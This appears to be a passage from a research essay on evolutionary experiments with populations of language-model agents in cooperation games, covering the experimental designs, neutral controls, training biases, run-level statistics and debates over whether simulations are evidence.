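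The wording of the instruction caused a similar problem. Willis and colleagues used four words to represent the collective attitude, "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" and "prosocial". In the shared resource game, all three models wrote programs from the word "collective" that were more like the selfish programs than like those from the other three words. A user who copies a successful instruction into a different game may get programs that follow a different principle.

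### Networks and languages

In these populations, any agent could in principle meet or learn from any other. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, instead places fifty GPT-4o agents on networks to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents' principles are prompts in English, French or Hindi, which replicate and mutate for a hundred generations.

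Cooperation persisted in every language and on every network, but was steadier in some than in others. It was highest on scale-free networks, where a few agents have many connections and most have only a few. It fluctuated most on fully connected networks, where every agent is connected to every other, and on star networks, where all connections run through one central agent. On most networks, agents that cooperated more also earned more, so selection could favour them. This relationship was missing on the fully connected and star networks.

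Populations instructed in French were the most volatile, those instructed in Hindi drifted towards defection, and those instructed in English kept a balanced mixture of principles. All the agents ran on the same model, so knowing which model they used would not have been enough to predict these differences. But translated instructions may differ in tone as well as language, so showing that the language itself matters would require several independent translations of the same principles.

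### Why the results differ

GPT-5.4 Mini appears in two of these experiments with nearly opposite results. When pairs of agents played the repeated dilemma without errors, its aggressive attitude took over in only 2% of runs from an equal start. In the public goods game with groups of 64, 65% of all users ended up with its selfish version. The experiments differ in what agents see, what they copy and how selection works:

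| Experiment | What an agent sees | What passes on | How selection works |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vallinder and Hughes** | The recipient's last gift and up to two earlier links | The text, which newcomers rewrite | The better half survives |
| **Gupta and colleagues** | Its own results, some results of others and the group's norm | The norm that wins the vote | Agents vote and judge others' success for themselves |
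| **Zúñiga Bolívar** | All of one partner's moves | The attitude | High scorers replace others until one attitude is left |
| **Willis and colleagues (2026)** | How many others cooperated | The model and the attitude | Users compare payoffs with one other user |
| ***Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*** | Its neighbours' play in a repeated dilemma | The text, with mutations | Successful prompts replicate on a network |

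The most important difference is probably what an agent sees. In the donor game and the repeated dilemma, an agent can withhold cooperation from a particular defector and continue to cooperate with everyone else. A player in a group of 64 knows only the number of cooperators, so if it stops contributing, it hurts cooperators as much as defectors. Selfish agents therefore keep most of their advantage, and copying by payoff spreads their attitude.

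*CoopEval*, which compares ways of sustaining cooperation among language models, supports this explanation. In its experiments, recent models consistently defected in dilemmas they played only once, whether or not they could reason at length first. They cooperated most when they could sign contracts that made payments depend on the outcome or let a mediator decide for them. Both mechanisms change the incentives, so the models don't need to be generous to cooperate.

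Whether a principle can improve as it spreads depends on what is copied. Newcomers in the donor game could combine several survivors' ideas and add protections of their own, while users in the simulation by Willis and colleagues could only choose among six combinations of model and attitude.

Selection was also much stronger in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, which replaced half of the population every generation, than in Willis and colleagues'. Willis and colleagues used the Fermi rule with an intensity of 1 and payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, so a user who meets someone with a payoff 0.1 higher copies that person 52% of the time, compared with 50% if payoffs made no difference. This weak preference could build up over 2,000 generations, while Vallinder and Hughes's donor game lasted only ten. When Willis and colleagues made selection four times as strong, the collective attitude generally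 became even rarer.

The number of runs affects how reliable each result is. Vallinder and Hughes needed a model response for every gift, which cost about $10 per Claude run, and they did five runs per condition. Gupta and colleagues did ten. Both Zúñiga Bolívar and Willis and colleagues had models write programs in advance, which allowed 500 and 100 runs respectively, but those agents can't adapt their principles after seeing how others fared.

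These experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much each difference matters. A designer could start with the large public goods game, let every player see who had contributed, and let players withhold benefits from those who hadn't. If cooperation then survived with the same models and copying rule, the main obstacle would have been that players lacked information about individuals and any way to act on it. If cooperation still collapsed, the designer could next change what users copy, by letting them pass on and rewrite the principles themselves.

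## Checking whether copying caused the cooperation

Suppose the agents in such an experiment give away 40% of their resources in the first generation and 80% in the tenth. The designer would like to conclude that generous principles earned more and that agents copied them. But the rise may have other causes, and each needs its own test:

| Other explanation | Test | Result that counts against copying |
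|---|---|---|
| **Rewriting makes principles more cooperative** | Choose survivors at random | Cooperation rises just as much |
| **Agents work out for themselves that cooperation pays** | Withhold the scores and the selection rule | Cooperation no longer rises |
| **The model cooperates because of its training** | Create agents without an inherited principle | They cooperate as much as the last generation |
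| **The model recognises a famous game** | Change the names, labels and payoffs | Cooperation disappears |
| **The run was lucky** | Repeat the whole run | Most repeats show no rise |

### Choosing survivors at random

When newcomers rewrite the advice they receive, the rewriting may push principles in one direction even if nobody selects the better ones. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models rewrite short programs 300 times in a row and kept every valid version, good or bad. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the rewrites returned to a structure that had already appeared. A conventional method, which replaces a random part of a program with new random code, didn't converge in this way. The researchers studied the programs' form, not their behaviour, so the result doesn't show whether rewriting makes principles more generous. But designers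 can't assume that a model's rewrites go equally in all directions.

A neutral condition measures this push by keeping the rewriting but choosing at random who survives and whose principle newcomers receive. Selection then can't explain any steady change that remains. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), published in October, included such a condition.

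Their populations consisted of twenty agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent multiplied the same five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, they were fined 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, mistakes carried no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for every token they wrote (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). When an agent went bankrupt, a newcomer replaced it, using a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. In the neutral condition, which had no money, two random agents left each round, and the newcomers' prompts were based on those of randomly chosen agents.

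The agents didn't know how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt. They received no feedback and remembered nothing from earlier rounds, so they couldn't adapt their behaviour to the market. The populations could change only as new prompts replaced old ones. These are the averages over ten runs of each condition:

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
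|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fines for mistakes** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| **Charge per token** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **Neutral** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the first market, accuracy rose by 57 points under selection, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where survival was random. The two conditions ended only 27 points apart, so selection doesn't account for the whole rise. In the second market, accuracy fell by 27 points under selection and ended 57 points below the neutral condition. The fall alone therefore understates the effect of selection, which may have had to overcome a push towards longer and more accurate answers.

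With only ten runs, the changes in the neutral condition could still be due to chance. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four market changes to selection. They exclude the rise in token use in the first market because token use there ended too close to its level in the neutral condition. The neutral populations also replaced two agents a round, while the market with fines replaced only 0.74 on average, so the neutral prompts were rewritten more. The comparison may therefore understate the effect of fines on accuracy.

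These agents never traded or communicated, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about cooperation. It does show that selection can change a trait it doesn't directly reward. Charging for tokens greatly reduced accuracy because the agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and were more often right. Checking a partner's principle also takes tokens, so a market that charges for them might remove the checks that protect conditional cooperators, even if its designer never meant to select against cooperation.

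Pilgrim and colleagues point out that Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out a rewriting bias in the donor game. A neutral version of that game would let six random agents survive instead of the six richest. It would also have to hide or shuffle the scores that newcomers read alongside the advice, because newcomers could otherwise still favour the advice of successful agents.

### Cooperation that comes from training

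A model may cooperate from the first round because of its training. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the norms in their populations depend on the model's biases, the prompt and the settings that control randomness, as well as on learning and voting.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), also published in October, tested five models in a game where contributing is sometimes pointless. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep what they have left. If it falls short, they lose it all with a probability stated in the prompt.

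If every player pays an equal share of the target, which is 20 units, each keeps 20. If no one pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk. The group therefore does better on average by paying nothing when the risk is below one half, and by reaching the target when it is above. Yet four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero. A very cautious player might do the same to avoid any chance of losing everything. But neither caution nor concern for the others can explain paying when the risk is zero, because the payment then benefits no one.

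The table shows how much each agent contributed in two versions of the game without risk. It also shows what agents paid after the outcome was settled, in games with five scripted partners who always contributed 4:

| Model | No risk | No risk, told that only its own payoff matters | After the outcome was settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
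| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 16.2 |

Four models paid to prevent a disaster that could not happen. Three of them nearly or mostly stopped when the prompt stated their goal, while more neutral wording without that goal made little difference. Grok 4.20 kept paying almost everything it had. (The prompt didn't show the running total, so some payments after the pool had reached its target may have been arithmetic errors.)

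A population of such agents would look cooperative before anyone had copied anything. But pointless contributions don't prove that a tendency came from training, because agents could also learn a norm and then follow it rigidly where it serves no purpose. To tell the two apart, a designer has to vary the agents' history:

- Measure cooperation in the first generation, before any copying. A learned norm can account only for what comes later.
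- Take the inherited principle out of a late agent's prompt. If the agent cooperates as much as before, it didn't need the principle.
- Start several populations of the same model with different principles. If they all end up with the same behaviour whatever they started with, and do so in the neutral condition too, the model's own tendency is the likelier explanation.

The designer should also use one fixed version of the model throughout, because further training can change cooperation by itself. *Avalon-M1* (2026) tracks a model during training on collective rewards. The model's contributions in a public goods game peaked after 100 training steps, collapsed by step 150 and had partly recovered by step 200. If a company updated its model halfway through an experiment, the designer could mistake a change like this for the spread of a principle.

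### Recognising a famous game

A language model may respond to the familiar words of the prisoner's dilemma without working out what the payoffs imply. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested this by disguising the game one step at a time. Four older models each played 50 rounds against a copy of themselves, with instructions to maximise their own payoff. The table shows how often they cooperated:

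| Version of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Named as the prisoner's dilemma** | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Name removed** | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Name removed, payoffs rescaled** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| **Moves also renamed Circle and Square** | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when their moves were called Cooperate and Defect. With neutral labels, they cooperated about half the time or less, although the incentives were the same. In six other dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels, they cooperated in 0% to 39% of moves. The smallest model defected when given the game's name and often cooperated without it, so recognizing the game can also make a model less cooperative.

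Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models in their tournament were reasoning, not just remembering. They note that the models faced opponents that no earlier tournament had included, played in different styles despite presumably being trained on the same literature, and explained their moves in terms of what their opponents had done. The first point is the strongest, because other differences in training could explain the different styles, and a model's explanation may not match the real cause of its move. Even a model that reasons about its partner can lean towards cooperation because of a familiar word.

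A designer should therefore use neutral labels throughout the process, starting with the first generation. If cooperation still rises, the agents' recognising the words is unlikely to be the cause. Using neutral labels only in the final test instead checks whether the principle the agents have learned works outside its original wording.

Rescaling the payoffs is another check, because multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the game unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) does this with ten scales and five languages. It also notes that the wording of a prompt sometimes affects cooperation as much as the choice of model does. If agents copy by the Fermi rule, which depends on the units of payoff, the designer has to convert the scores back to the original scale before agents compare them.

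### Why twelve agents can be one observation

If six cooperators and six defectors copy one another at random, regardless of payoffs, until all twelve hold the same principle, that principle will be cooperative in half of runs.

Suppose twelve agents copy one another, so that a single coin toss decides whether they all cooperate, and all twelve end up cooperating. The chance of this was one in two. If each agent had tossed its own coin, the chance would have been one in 4,096. Counting the agents as twelve separate results therefore overstates the evidence. To have evidence as strong as twelve independent agents would give, the designer would need twelve separate runs that all ended in cooperation.

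Agents in a run usually resemble each other. If the correlation between them is *ρ*, a run with *n* agents gives as much information about the average as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent agents would. Twelve agents are equivalent to 5.7 independent ones at a correlation of 0.1, 1.8 at 0.5, and 1 when they all behave identically. Adding agents to a run therefore helps much less than adding runs.

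Pilgrim and colleagues followed this rule. Their agents gave 15,000 answers, but the statistical tests compared only ten runs per condition. In each of eight of the ten runs with a token charge, all the agents at the end descended from a single founder.

A few runs can be enough if the difference is large and consistent. If a designer does five runs with selection and five neutral ones, and all five with selection end up more cooperative than any neutral run, chance alone would produce that result one time in 252. With three runs of each kind, it would do so one time in 20. But results are often less consistent. For example, only three of Vallinder and Hughes's five Claude populations established cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) averages over three runs, and in some of its games the outcome varied greatly with the random seed when models answered without reasoning first.

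The designer needs several prompts as well as several runs, because repeating one prompt doesn't show how the model behaves when the wording changes. In the prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse*, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 100% of its moves, however many past rounds it could see. A hundred more runs with the same prompt would probably look the same.

### Testing the norm itself

Selection may have caused the rise in cooperation without producing a norm that will last. Five further tests can show whether it has.

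The designer can add a few defectors early in the run and again much later, when drift may have weakened the agents' defences. The norm has failed if the defectors earn more than the agents around them and others copy them, or if cooperators stop cooperating with one another. Total cooperation can fall without the norm failing, because conditional cooperators ought to defect against defectors. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe defection as contagious because every larger model stopped cooperating when its partner was Llama-3-8B. But their matches had only two players, so we can't tell from them whether the larger models would have gone on to defect against cooperators.

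Defectors can also spread without doing visible damage at first. In the collective risk game studied by Willis and colleagues, cooperative groups contributed more than the target required, so a selfish player could hold back without endangering the target and earn more. A designer should therefore track how many agents hold each principle as well as how well the group does.

One test is to replace the original agents one at a time until none remain, letting each newcomer learn the principle in the usual way. If cooperation falls with each arrival, the agents aren't passing the norm on. If newcomers who have no chance to learn the principle cooperate equally well, the norm isn't what makes them cooperate.

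Replacing even one agent can reveal a weakness. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target in Huynh and colleagues' game, but groups with five Gemini agents and one Qwen3-235B agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round, and the Gemini agents had contributed exactly their share, so there was no surplus to cover the shortfall.

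To test the norm against noise, the designer can make two copies of a population, force one agent in one copy to make a mistaken move, and count the rounds until both copies earn the same again. The test needs several pairs of copies because language models also vary by chance. The norm fails the test if one mistake sets off endless retaliation, as it does between two tit-for-tat players.

One check is to pair an agent with scripted partners and with agents from other runs. The agent fails if it treats every partner alike, or if it cooperates only with agents from its own run because they share some private signal. In 1,000 games with scripted partners, Huynh and colleagues found that the models played exactly the best response in only 186. In all 186, the best response was to contribute an equal share, which most of the models tended to do anyway.

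Most of the models responded to their partners in some way, but this alone isn't evidence of learning. Singh and colleagues report that models respond to a change in a partner's strategy within a few rounds, but tit for tat, a fixed rule that learns nothing, responds after one round.

One check is to compare what agents say with what they do. Huynh and colleagues asked agents, outside the game, whether paying an equal share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed. In the game, however, they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk.

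A written principle also needs checking, because it may not guide the agent's behaviour. The designer can ask a separate reader to predict Rose's next fifty moves from her principle, and then from Bill's. If Bill's principle predicts Rose's moves as well as her own does, and the two principles call for different moves, hers isn't guiding her. A more direct test is to swap their principles and see whether their behaviour swaps too.

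### Whether simulations are evidence

Eckhart Arnold argues in *Explaining Altruism* that computer models in Axelrod's tradition have told us hardly anything about how altruism really evolves. He thinks a simulation explains a real process only if it includes all the causes known to matter, its result holds across the range of error in measuring its inputs, and it reproduces the features we want to explain. By his account, nearly all the models fail the second of these requirements and many also fail the first.

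His best example concerns sticklebacks, small fish that sometimes swim towards a predator to inspect it. In 1987 the biologist Manfred Milinski used a mirror to give a stickleback an apparent companion. When the companion hung back, the fish stopped too, which looked like tit for tat. But a fish may advance with a companion simply because having one makes it less likely to be the one eaten. After ten years of debate, Milinski and a colleague concluded that they couldn't tell from the data whether the fish were cooperating.

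In *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities*, Arnold (2013) adds that such a model proves only that a result follows from its assumptions. Changing the assumptions can change the result. For example, when the tournament includes all 26 strategies that a machine with at most two internal states can play, the unforgiving grim trigger wins. He accepts that a proof of possibility is useful if it is very surprising, if it supplies a missing step in the best explanation of something, or if researchers can trace the same mechanism in a real setting.

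Orr had made a milder complaint in his review of Danielson's 1998 volume. He wrote that some simulations have starting conditions and parameters so specific that it is hard to see where they would arise naturally, but he thought few of the essays in the volume had this fault.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman, reviewing *Explaining Altruism*, replied that the purpose of a model is to leave out causes. Physicists do this with frictionless planes, and biologists with populations that mix at random. A simulation isolates one mechanism and tests whether it could have contributed to what we observe. He also suggested that the results may be fragile because altruism itself is fragile, citing rush-hour traffic as an example. Archie Fields, in *Empirical Support and Relevance for Models of the Evolution of Cooperation*, goes further and rejects the claim that these models lack empirical support.

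Zollman is right that a mechanism can be worth testing before anyone knows whether it operates in nature. The experiments on language models are mostly tests of this sort, and Pilgrim and colleagues describe theirs as demonstrating one set of sufficient conditions. But such a test can't show how often the mechanism operates outside the simulation or how strong it is there, which is what Arnold wanted to know.

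His objection is weaker for artificial agents than for fish. A biologist has to estimate what an animal gains by helping, while the designer of a trading platform can set the payoffs and write the copying rule. Arnold himself allows that the gap between experiment and reality can close when people build an institution to match an experiment. He discusses research on online auctions by Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels, in which a buyer pays first and the seller may then keep the money and send nothing:

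| Market | Buyers willing to buy | Sellers who shipped |
|---|---|---|
| **Strangers, with no information about the seller** | 37% | 39% |
| **Strangers who can see the seller's record** | 56% | 73% |
| **The same partners throughout** | 83% | 87% |

An auction site can adopt a similar feedback system and compare its own figures with these. A platform for artificial agents could do the same with a copying rule.

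The objection that simulations build in their conclusions is harder to answer when the agents are language models. A critic could read the assumptions in Danielson's programs, but nobody can list the assumptions a language model acquires in training. The designer has to look for them by changing the model, the wording and the size of the population.

Population size alone can change which model spreads through copying. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their mixed groups to calculate which model would spread if agents copied high scorers. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same game, it was Qwen3-235B, which contributed less than its partners. At 90% risk, groups would then reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the models were picked at random. In a population of thirty that formed new groups at random, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread instead at moderate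 and high risk. The switch happened at only seven or eight agents, so a designer who had tested a single group of six would have made the wrong prediction for a slightly larger population.
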